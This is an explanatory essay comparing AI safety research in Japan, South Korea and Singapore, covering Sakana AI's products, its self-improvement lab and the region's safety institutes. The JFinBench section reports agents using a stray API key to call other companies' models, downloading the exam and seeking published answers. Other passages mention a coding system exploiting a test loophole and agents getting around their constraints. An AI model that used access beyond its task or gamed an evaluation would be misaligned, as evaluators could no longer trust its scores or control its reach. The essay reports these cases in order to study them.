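Sakana's most capable product, Fugu, is a language model that directs other language models. It may answer a simple request itself. For a harder one, it chooses several models, gives each a part of the work, checks the results and combines them into one answer. In June 2026, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* reported that the top version, Fugu Ultra, matched Anthropic's Fable 5 across a range of difficult tests. A second version of Fugu Ultra, which did not have Fable 5 among the models it directed, came out in September and scored 48.3 on a test of reading charts, against 29.5 for Fable 5, according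 to Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026).

For its Namazu models, Sakana takes open models, which anyone can download, and trains them further for Japanese language and business. Namazu Small, announced in November, is built on an Nvidia model of the same size, with 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sakana AI (2026) reports that Namazu Small scored 73.5 on a test of web research, against 29.3 for Nvidia's own finished version. Namazu Small did slightly worse than Nvidia's model on simple factual questions answered from memory.

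The company has also named an upcoming model, Sawara. If Sakana trains Sawara from scratch, the model's quality will show how well the company can do without other developers' work.

Fugu performs like a frontier model, but it relies on models that other companies trained, so Sakana is not quite a frontier lab. A safety researcher there could see how Fugu divides up a task but couldn't look inside any closed model it calls. But few companies are better placed to study what goes wrong when many models work together.

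### A laboratory for self-improving AI

In June 2026 Sakana opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Catastrophic risk researchers worry about this because a system could become much more capable before anyone had checked that it was safe.

Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out four stages. Sakana would begin with models designed to carry out long tasks instead of chatting. These models would do scientific research by themselves, then write and test their successors' code. By the last stage, the method would be cheap enough for smaller countries to build advanced AI without enormous data centres.

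Some of the early steps already exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana developed with the University of British Columbia in 2025, maintains a growing collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its score on a software engineering test more than doubled, rising by 30 percentage points. In March 2026, *Nature* published a paper on another Sakana system, the AI Scientist, which generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results.

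The later stages are a bet, since nobody has yet proved that self-improvement can make up for having far fewer chips, as The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself* points out. Sakana also has plenty of competition, because many AI companies are already experimenting with the same idea, as Riethmüller notes in *AIs that program themselves*.

Sakana AI has seen three kinds of failure in its own experiments. An evolving system may drift away from the conditions it was designed for, a change may pass the tests and then fail in real use, and agents may find ways around their constraints. The company calls these failures the central engineering problem of self-improvement. It promises to publish negative results and to design its systems with "verifiable safeguards", but gave no details about these safeguards.

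An agent that gets around its constraints is a textbook alignment problem, so Sakana's engineers are already working on part of what the field studies. Anthropic has warned of a larger danger, which The Decoder summarises as AI driving its own development faster than institutions can keep up. Sakana did not discuss this danger in its announcement.

Reducing the computing power the method needs could add to that danger. If self-improvement needs a vast data centre, governments can monitor the handful of companies able to attempt it, but monitoring will be much harder if modest hardware is enough.

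### Who works on safety at Sakana?

Sakana AI lists four teams, for research, applied work, products and administration, and none for safety. Its advertisement for the self-improvement laboratory gives recruits four duties, none of which is safety research: discovering new principles of machine intelligence, building simulated worlds in which agents can plan, applying evolutionary methods to fields such as cybersecurity, and building the computer systems needed for this work.

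The laboratory is also hard to get into. It expects full-time recruits to have already changed the course of AI, which rules out nearly everyone in Japan's volunteer groups. Its four-month internships, however, give more weight to ability and drive than to a track record.

Sakana AI launched a group more closely connected to safety, the Security Research Group, on 20 November 2026. The group studies how AI agents can work together to defend computer systems, and "the security and safety of AI itself". It is separate from the commercial business and plans to share its research openly. It will start with the agents that defenders use, because these need privileged access to the systems they protect. Sakana AI says the group wants to find out how to limit each agent's authority to its task, how to trace why an agent acted, and how to keep defensive tools from being used for attack.

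Limiting what an agent can do and tracing its reasons are also problems for anyone who wants to keep control of a very capable AI system. Three members of the group working full time on these problems would be more than the 2.5 full-time jobs Koskinen had counted three months earlier.

This supports the frontier-lab explanation only in part. Sakana has been working since 2024 on AI that improves AI, and took about two years to set up such a group. The launch post is mostly about the growing number of known software flaws and the attackers who use AI to exploit them. These threats also affect countries with no AI lab, and much the same threats pushed J-AISI towards testing models' hacking abilities. Sakana also mentions the failures of its self-improving agents, but more briefly.

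Sakana's products may do more to make AI risk a domestic matter. Fugu-Cyber, a version of Fugu for security work, scored 86.9% on CyberGym, a test based on real software flaws. Skill at finding flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so J-AISI now has a Japanese system worth testing. Sakana also set up a subsidiary for defence and intelligence in November. Takahashi listed autonomous weapons among the serious AI risks, and Sakana says it uses technical design and contract terms to prevent its products from being used to apply lethal force autonomously. This is a company policy rather than a research programme, but Sakana would need research to find out how well such limits hold.

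### An exam with a missing picture

Sakana AI has published more than a hundred posts, and none of their titles mentions alignment. One post from 2025 is about AI cheating, published after a Sakana system that wrote code for graphics chips exploited a loophole in the test of its results.

Relevant work isn't always obvious from its title, however. Some of Sakana's most interesting observations of AI behaviour are in a post about JFinBench, a test of financial knowledge. Sakana's researchers gave 12 models 321 questions from six Japanese qualifications, including those for accountants and tax advisers.

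In a trial run, the researchers let the models use a computer but made some mistakes setting it up. A question on inheritance tax depended on a family tree and diagrams of two plots of land, but the models were not given these images. The computer also held a key that gave access to other companies' models.

Two agents found the key and used it. One, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, called Google's models eight times to read images, including pages of the exam paper, which it had found online and downloaded. It reasoned that this was acceptable because it would take only the figures, not the answer. It then solved the question itself. The other agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 59 calls to other models. It asked one of them to solve the whole question, had its sums checked and tried to find out which past exam the question was based on.

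Neither agent broke a rule, because nobody had told them not to use other models. For the final runs, the researchers supplied the picture, took away the key and banned agents from looking up published answers. They then had another AI model audit the records of 11,556 attempts and found eight in which an agent had looked at the answers.

The practical lessons Sakana AI drew were to remove keys that agents don't need, state clearly what agents may use, and check the records. An alignment researcher might also ask whether more capable agents are more likely to use a forbidden key, and whether they would admit it afterwards. Sakana's staff and many people outside the company could investigate these questions.

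### What researchers can do without a lab

Experiments on how models behave can be cheap. Running all 321 questions on all 12 models three times, without tools, would cost about $1,400 at the prices Sakana reports. Letting the models use a computer would cost more, but a small grant could still pay for a useful study.

Looking inside a model is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders download GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so most interpretability researchers have to use open models. The best open model in Sakana's test, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 83.4 without tools, against 93.6 for GPT-6 Astra. That is close enough for many experiments, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about ten of Nvidia's latest Rubin chips. Shiba AI Lab has almost no money and couldn't rent that much hardware for long. A model with 30 billion parameters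 fits easily on one chip. Researchers can learn a lot from models of that size, though not everything they find will be true of larger ones.

Computing power is therefore a better argument for a domestic lab than access to models, though a university or J-AISI could also provide computing power. But researchers who depend on foreign models risk losing access to them. In June 2026 Sakana AI pointed to recent export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as evidence that access could disappear overnight. This risk applies to the most capable closed models, but not to open models that researchers have already downloaded.

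### Foreign labs in Tokyo

A foreign lab could fill part of the gap by doing research in Tokyo, as Google has. Ha led Google's team there, and Contrary Research lists several former employees of Google Brain and Google DeepMind among Sakana's early hires. A lab is supposed to help a field grow in this way, with people learning their trade at a large company and then leaving to start something new.

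However, they started a company that develops AI, which is unsurprising given Ha's research on systems that organise and improve themselves. People who leave a lab tend to continue the work they did there, so a Tokyo office is likely to lead to new safety groups only if some of its staff work on safety.

OpenAI opened an office in Tokyo in April 2024, led by a former head of Amazon's cloud business in Japan. Anthropic opened one in October 2025, when it signed its agreement with J-AISI. Both companies employ safety researchers, but an office for sales and government relations adds to the Japanese field only if some of those researchers work there. Even three or four in Tokyo would make a visible difference to a field this small, and they could supervise students and help volunteers choose better projects.

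Without such jobs, Japan can lose researchers to foreign labs. If those labs' safety teams hire only in San Francisco or London, Japan loses an experienced person every time they hire one of its researchers.

### Which came first abroad?

Safety research predates the frontier labs, which does not fit the idea that such labs create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, in 2000, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005. DeepMind followed in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. Some of the labs' founders were already worried about AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that it was the risk that concerned him most this century. To some extent, people who already feared a catastrophe created the labs' safety teams.

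Former OpenAI researchers started Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and the centre's work on testing models grew into METR, an independent evaluation group. These founders had worked on safety at OpenAI, so they could continue that work after they left.

Canada has AI safety non-profits but no frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, founded LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. A famous professor who raises money from donors for a new institute can evidently do some of what a frontier lab would do. Takahashi and Yamakawa have tried something similar with ALIGN, but without Bengio's fame or donors.

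A lab may therefore amplify the concern its founders and staff already have, but do much less if they have little. Sakana is a weak test of this because it does not train frontier models and its self-improvement laboratory is only six months old. But it has had investors, computers and well over a hundred employees, which is more than many safety groups abroad started with. A successful AI company in Tokyo was not enough to give Japan a safety field by 2026.

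### A trillion yen for robots

Japan is about to have a much larger AI developer, Noetra. ケータイ Watch's *Noetraら、フィジカルAIに向けて国産AI開発を本格始動 ソフトバンクら44社が出資* (2026) ("Noetra and partners begin full-scale development of Japanese AI for physical AI, with investment from SoftBank and others, 44 companies in all") reported the start of work in July. Noetra's backers include SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The company is developing a multimodal model, which handles several kinds of data, as a basis for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

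The government has committed up to 1 trillion yen over five years. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that Noetra's project will get 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 financial year and that further money depends on progress. The company plans to use 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, according to *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project* (Hsiao, 2026).

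Noetra could lead the world in AI for factories without having a frontier general-purpose model. Its engineers will have to think about safety because robots can injure people, and Japanese manufacturers have long experience with such hazards. But this work would not necessarily lead to research on whether a model deceives its users or could escape human control. Noetra is also too new to judge by its publications.

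The project is part of Japan's ambition to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China. Japan will declare this aim in the revised versions of its three main national security documents, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The documents will also include plans to rely less on foreign AI and invest heavily in automated driving and AI for machines. South Korea's government is also backing national models, through a competition between developers.

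A large domestic developer would make AI a national concern, but officials might treat the company mainly as an asset to protect. A government with a trillion yen at stake may be slower to ask whether the company is building something dangerous.

The same money gives the government a way to insist on safety research. Because later payments depend on progress, officials could make tests for dangerous abilities one of the conditions. They could also ask Noetra to lend some of its computing power to outside researchers. One per cent of the planned chips would have enough memory to hold more than 25 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At Koskinen's estimate of the cost of a researcher, a thousandth of the trillion yen would employ about 20 people for five years, enough to match Japan's share of machine learning.

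## South Korea and Singapore as comparisons

South Korea already links safety tests to public money for AI developers. Its government pays companies to build national models, and its AI safety institute evaluates those models. But as in Japan, most people work in a language other than English, large firms offer secure jobs, and effective altruism has few followers. Singapore works in English and recruits researchers from abroad, but like Japan it has no frontier lab.

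If the English-language barrier is Japan's main obstacle, Singapore should have the strongest field for its size, and South Korea's should look much like Japan's. If the main obstacle is the lack of large domestic developers, South Korea should be ahead. This comparison counts only work on mass harm or loss of human control, which excludes much of what the South Korean and Singaporean governments call AI safety.

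### South Korea's contest for national models

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to develop general-purpose models. The government planned to spend around 200 billion won ($136 million) on chips, data and staff, and to drop one team every six months until two were left in the first half of 2027 (The Korea Times, 2025). Instead, Naver and NC AI were both eliminated in the first round, and the other three teams advanced to the third round in August 2026 (Money Today, 2026).

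South Korea's government has proposed 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a frontier-model programme in 2027, more than 20 times the contest's original budget. New competitors will be able to apply, and the two finalists will not get the money automatically, according to Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*.

The engineer who replied to Koskinen quotes a representative of the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) as saying at a July 2026 panel that the institute evaluates the performance and safety of every model in the contest every six months. FAR.AI, which organised the panel, did not include the remark in its published account. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads the institute, confirmed part of it in November, telling ZDNet Korea that the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the national model project. The contest had completed only two rounds by August, so the six-month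 cycle is still new.

A fixed cycle could still be valuable, because repeating the same tests could show whether each developer's models were becoming more dangerous and would give the institute's staff regular practice. But safety evaluations do not always test for catastrophic risks. The first one South Korea published for a local model covered Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which was not in the contest. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, two older foreign models. That ranking reveals little about whether any of the three could help someone make a weapon.

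### Six people who test dangerous abilities

Korea AISI opened in November 2024, nine months after J-AISI, and its remit is closer to catastrophic risk. Its *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need managing at national level: models that help people make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that get around human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. J-AISI's definition of AI safety mentions neither.

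South Korea's evaluation office had seven staff in September 2026, according to 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* ("Major countries step up checks on AI risk; South Korea has only six safety evaluators"). One handled law and standards. The other six tested whether models could assist cyberattacks or supply dangerous biological information, and whether users could get past the models' safeguards. They had five servers with AI chips, two of them rented.

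The figures reached the press through Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament who wants the institute to have its own budget and control over hiring. Lee therefore had a reason to stress how small the institute is, but the figures are probably right because they came from the ministry and the institute. They may leave out relevant people in other parts of the institute.

Korea AISI's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, or about $6.6 million. J-AISI's latest supplementary budget is about nine times as large. The South Korean government allocated 9.9 trillion won to AI in general for 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025), and the institute's share of that is less than a tenth of 1%.

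Like J-AISI, Korea AISI sits inside a larger public body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Lee argues that this makes it harder to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. The arrangement may also help, because ETRI is a permanent employer with experienced computer scientists who can move into AI safety. For example, SCAI's *Taewhi Lee* (2025), a profile on the website of a Singapore conference, describes the lead researcher on Korea AISI's safety framework as a specialist in large-scale data processing.

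Korea AISI has no right to access models before release. Kim complained that developers don't give an evaluator access just because it wants to test a model, and wants to secure access through diplomacy and law. By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). In the United States, five large developers were taking part in government tests before launch. Korea AISI also can't block a release. It gives its findings to companies and the government, which decide what to do.

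Much of what Kim told ZDNet Korea concerned everyday harm, including AI glasses in exam halls, agents that delete files or spend money, and a website where the public can report problems. In *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025), Kim described safety institutes around the world as moving from theoretical threats towards malicious use. Some of Kim's plans would still help research on loss of control, including AI systems that monitor what agents do, records that let investigators trace why an agent acted, and a test facility cut off from outside networks.

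### What the Seoul workshop shows about the Korean field

FAR.AI held its Alignment Workshop in Seoul on 6 July 2026 and drew nearly 200 people, about three times as many as the 2023 Tokyo conference. The workshop focused on catastrophic risk. According to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), speakers discussed how models learn to hide deception from the tools meant to catch it, whether AI systems can train other AI systems, and how to measure the factors that could contribute to a loss of control.

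Most of these experts seem to have been visiting. ICML was in Seoul at the time, and FAR.AI had held an earlier workshop in Singapore when ICLR was there. The account lists about 25 speakers and moderators. It links only Kim to a Korean institution and three others to Chinese ones. It doesn't include how many audience members lived in South Korea.

The event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, lists Kimin Lee, an assistant professor at the science university KAIST, as one of two members of the programme committee. At least one fairly junior Korean academic is therefore close enough to the field to help plan one of its main workshops. Over the two days after the workshop, the Ministry of Science and ICT hosted its own forum. The ministry's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* lists Microsoft, Google and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks,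 among its partners. The programme included a live contest in attacking AI systems.

At the worldwide rate, a machine-learning base the size of South Korea's would have about 46 full-time equivalents working on catastrophic AI risk. The six evaluators are about an eighth of that. South Korea would need 6 to 12 paid jobs outside government to match even Japan's low rate, but the paid posts that can be identified are all in the government institute.

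University researchers could close some of the gap, as they could in Japan. There seems to be no Korean equivalent of Koskinen's count, and foreigners could easily miss a reading group that advertises only in Korean. On the available evidence, South Korea may be ahead of Japan in testing models for the government, but not in independent research.

### Singapore's tests and research priorities

Singapore's best-known work on AI safety is mostly about governance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the AI Verify toolkit in 2022 to let organisations check their AI systems against governance principles, according to the International Science Council's *Singapore AI* (2026). A non-profit foundation under IMDA now runs AI Verify. These checks may make a bank's chatbot more reliable, but they aren't research on catastrophic risk.

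Singapore's government-designated safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Korea AISI and Singapore spent six months jointly studying whether AI agents leak private data. The two sides ran 12 scenarios through separate test systems, and both found that an agent can do a job perfectly and still reveal sensitive information. Such leaks are an ordinary privacy problem, but the same method could help governments agree on tests for dangerous models.

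Singapore has addressed catastrophic risk more directly, by hosting discussions of it. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities grew out of an April 2025 conference whose contributors included Taewhi Lee of Korea AISI. It divides research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. Singapore released a further consensus document in July 2026. These documents deal with the right problems, including loss of control, but visiting scientists can write much of such a text in a few days, so the documents are better evidence of Singapore's ability to bring researchers together than of how many live there.

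Japan's government may want a similar role. In April 2026, its Cabinet Office circulated a ruling-party proposal to consider hosting an international AI summit soon.

### An office and a paid fellowship

On 30 July 2026, just over three weeks after its workshop in Seoul, FAR.AI announced that it was opening an office in Singapore, its first outside the United States. In the press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), its chief growth officer, Edward Yee, attributes the choice to Singapore's technical ambition and strong institutions, and to relationships built over time with IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and the National University of Singapore (NUS).

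The press release's compliments to Singapore were backed by joint work. FAR.AI had already worked with the Cyber Security Agency on a paper about securing AI agents, which they presented in 2025. It also had research ties with Mohan Kankanhalli at NUS, and it is now testing with IMDA how persuasive chatbots are. These relationships began well before July 2026, so that month's consensus document is unlikely to be the reason the office came to Singapore.

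The chatbot project is a borderline case of catastrophic risk research. A highly persuasive AI system might manipulate the people meant to control it, but IMDA's stated concern is the effect on vulnerable users. FAR.AI's researchers do belong to the field, since its other work includes studying chemical, biological and nuclear risks for the European Commission. The announcement doesn't include a staff count or budget for Singapore. Even a staff of two would be useful, and twenty would probably outnumber all the paid independent researchers in Japan.

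The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) offers clearer evidence of paid research. Its announcement, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, describes a full-time fellowship from 21 September to 4 December 2026, whose subjects include loss of control over AI. Fellows receive S$5,000 a month, housing, travel, and support from a research manager and a mentor. Each project can spend up to $30,000 on computing, enough to pay the only employee of Tokyo's AGI Hub for two years.

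SASH does not name a funder or say how many places the fellowship has. If it took ten fellows for 11 weeks, they would add about two full-time equivalents over the year, roughly as many as all of Japan's safety groups could pay. The fellowship also pays the kind of visiting researcher whom Tokyo has been losing. But Singapore will lose them too in December if the fellows have no jobs to go to.

The mentors come from Oxford, FAR.AI, NUS, and the Chinese universities Tsinghua and Fudan. Singapore already offers researchers, in English and with a stipend, the kind of neutral ground that Koskinen hopes Japan can provide.

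None of this depends on a local frontier lab. EDB's *OpenAI, Nvidia and KPMG among major firms that have set up AI* reports that OpenAI is spending more than S$300 million on an applied laboratory in Singapore. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Bets S$300M on Singapore as Its Asian Applied AI Hub* (2026) explains that the laboratory will adapt existing models for local customers instead of developing new ones.

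### The three countries side by side

| Condition that might keep the field small | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working language other than English | Yes | Yes, though average English is better | No |
| Academic jobs that discourage new subjects | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Long careers with one employer | Yes | Partly: secure jobs at large firms, but much shorter tenure overall | Probably not |
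| Few effective altruists | Yes | Yes | Yes in total, unclear for its population |
| No frontier lab | Yes | Yes, but the state is paying companies to build national models | Yes |
| Public not very worried about AI | Partly: 28% more concerned than excited | Yes: 16% | Unclear |
| Public money that rarely reaches independent researchers | Yes | Unclear | Partly: agencies work with FAR.AI, on unknown terms |
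| **Known work on catastrophic risk** | 2.5 paid jobs outside government, about 60 unpaid researchers, J-AISI tests still in preparation | 6 government evaluators, little visible independent research | A paid fellowship and FAR.AI's office, numbers unknown |

Language is the explanation that best fits the table. Singapore is the only one of the three countries that works in English, and the only one where a foreign research group has opened an office and a local one pays fellows. South Korea weakens the case a little, because its English is better than Japan's but its independent field is not visibly larger. Singapore also has other attractions for a foreign non-profit, including public agencies willing to do research with it. Yee did not mention English among the reasons for choosing Singapore, though it may have seemed too obvious to mention.

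The frontier-lab explanation fits these countries less well. Singapore has paid research in this field without a frontier lab. South Korea has three companies competing to build national models, but the only clear result for the field is regular work for a few evaluators at a public institute that opened before the competition began. South Korea's experience is not a fair test of what a true frontier lab would do, and the much larger sums planned for 2027 could lead to a different result. If safety results counted heavily in the next competition, companies would have a good reason to hire people who study dangerous models.

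Lifetime employment also looks less important as an explanation when Japan is compared with South Korea. South Korean employees have been in their jobs for about half as long on average as Japanese employees, so many more of them should be free to change direction. The average may not represent the engineers who matter here, though, because an engineer at Samsung could be as reluctant to leave as one at NEC.

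Public attitudes are a poor guide to what governments do. South Koreans are less worried about AI than the Japanese, but South Korea's safety institute is more explicit than Japan's about models escaping human control. The comparison is weak evidence about the role of effective altruism, because Singapore would need only nine respondents in the movement's 2024 survey to match Germany's rate per person. The number of followers in a country may matter less than whether an organisation with money and experience decides to move there.

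### Size, government choice and luck

Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. The table covers three of these combinations, and several of its cells are unclear. It is enough to show that a country can have some paid research without a frontier lab, but not to show how much each condition contributes or whether two conditions that are harmless separately are harmful together.

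Singapore's size also distorts the comparison. It has about a twentieth of Japan's population, so one researcher there is equivalent per capita to about 20 in Japan. A single grant can make such a small field appear to be thriving.

Singapore's government has also chosen to attract AI organisations. Its investment agency, the Economic Development Board, republished FAR.AI's announcement as *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*. The government is also spending more than S$1 billion on public AI research, according to MDDI's *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan* (2026). The engineer who replied to Koskinen would call this the strategy that Japan lacks. But a government can choose this strategy whatever language its country uses, so Singapore's success may owe as much to policy as to English.

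Finally, a few people can change how these countries compare. If FAR.AI had opened its office in Seoul after the workshop, South Korea would now look like the success, and commentators might be crediting its national models. AI Safety Tokyo similarly depended on one person, Rogers. Singapore's office and fellowship are both less than five months old, so a comparison made in June 2026 would have found neither. A better test will be where SASH's first fellows are working in a year. If several have paid research jobs in Singapore, the city will have done something Tokyo has not. Singapore offers better pay than Japan for the first three months, but it will have the same problem as Japan if all the fellows have left for London or San Francisco.
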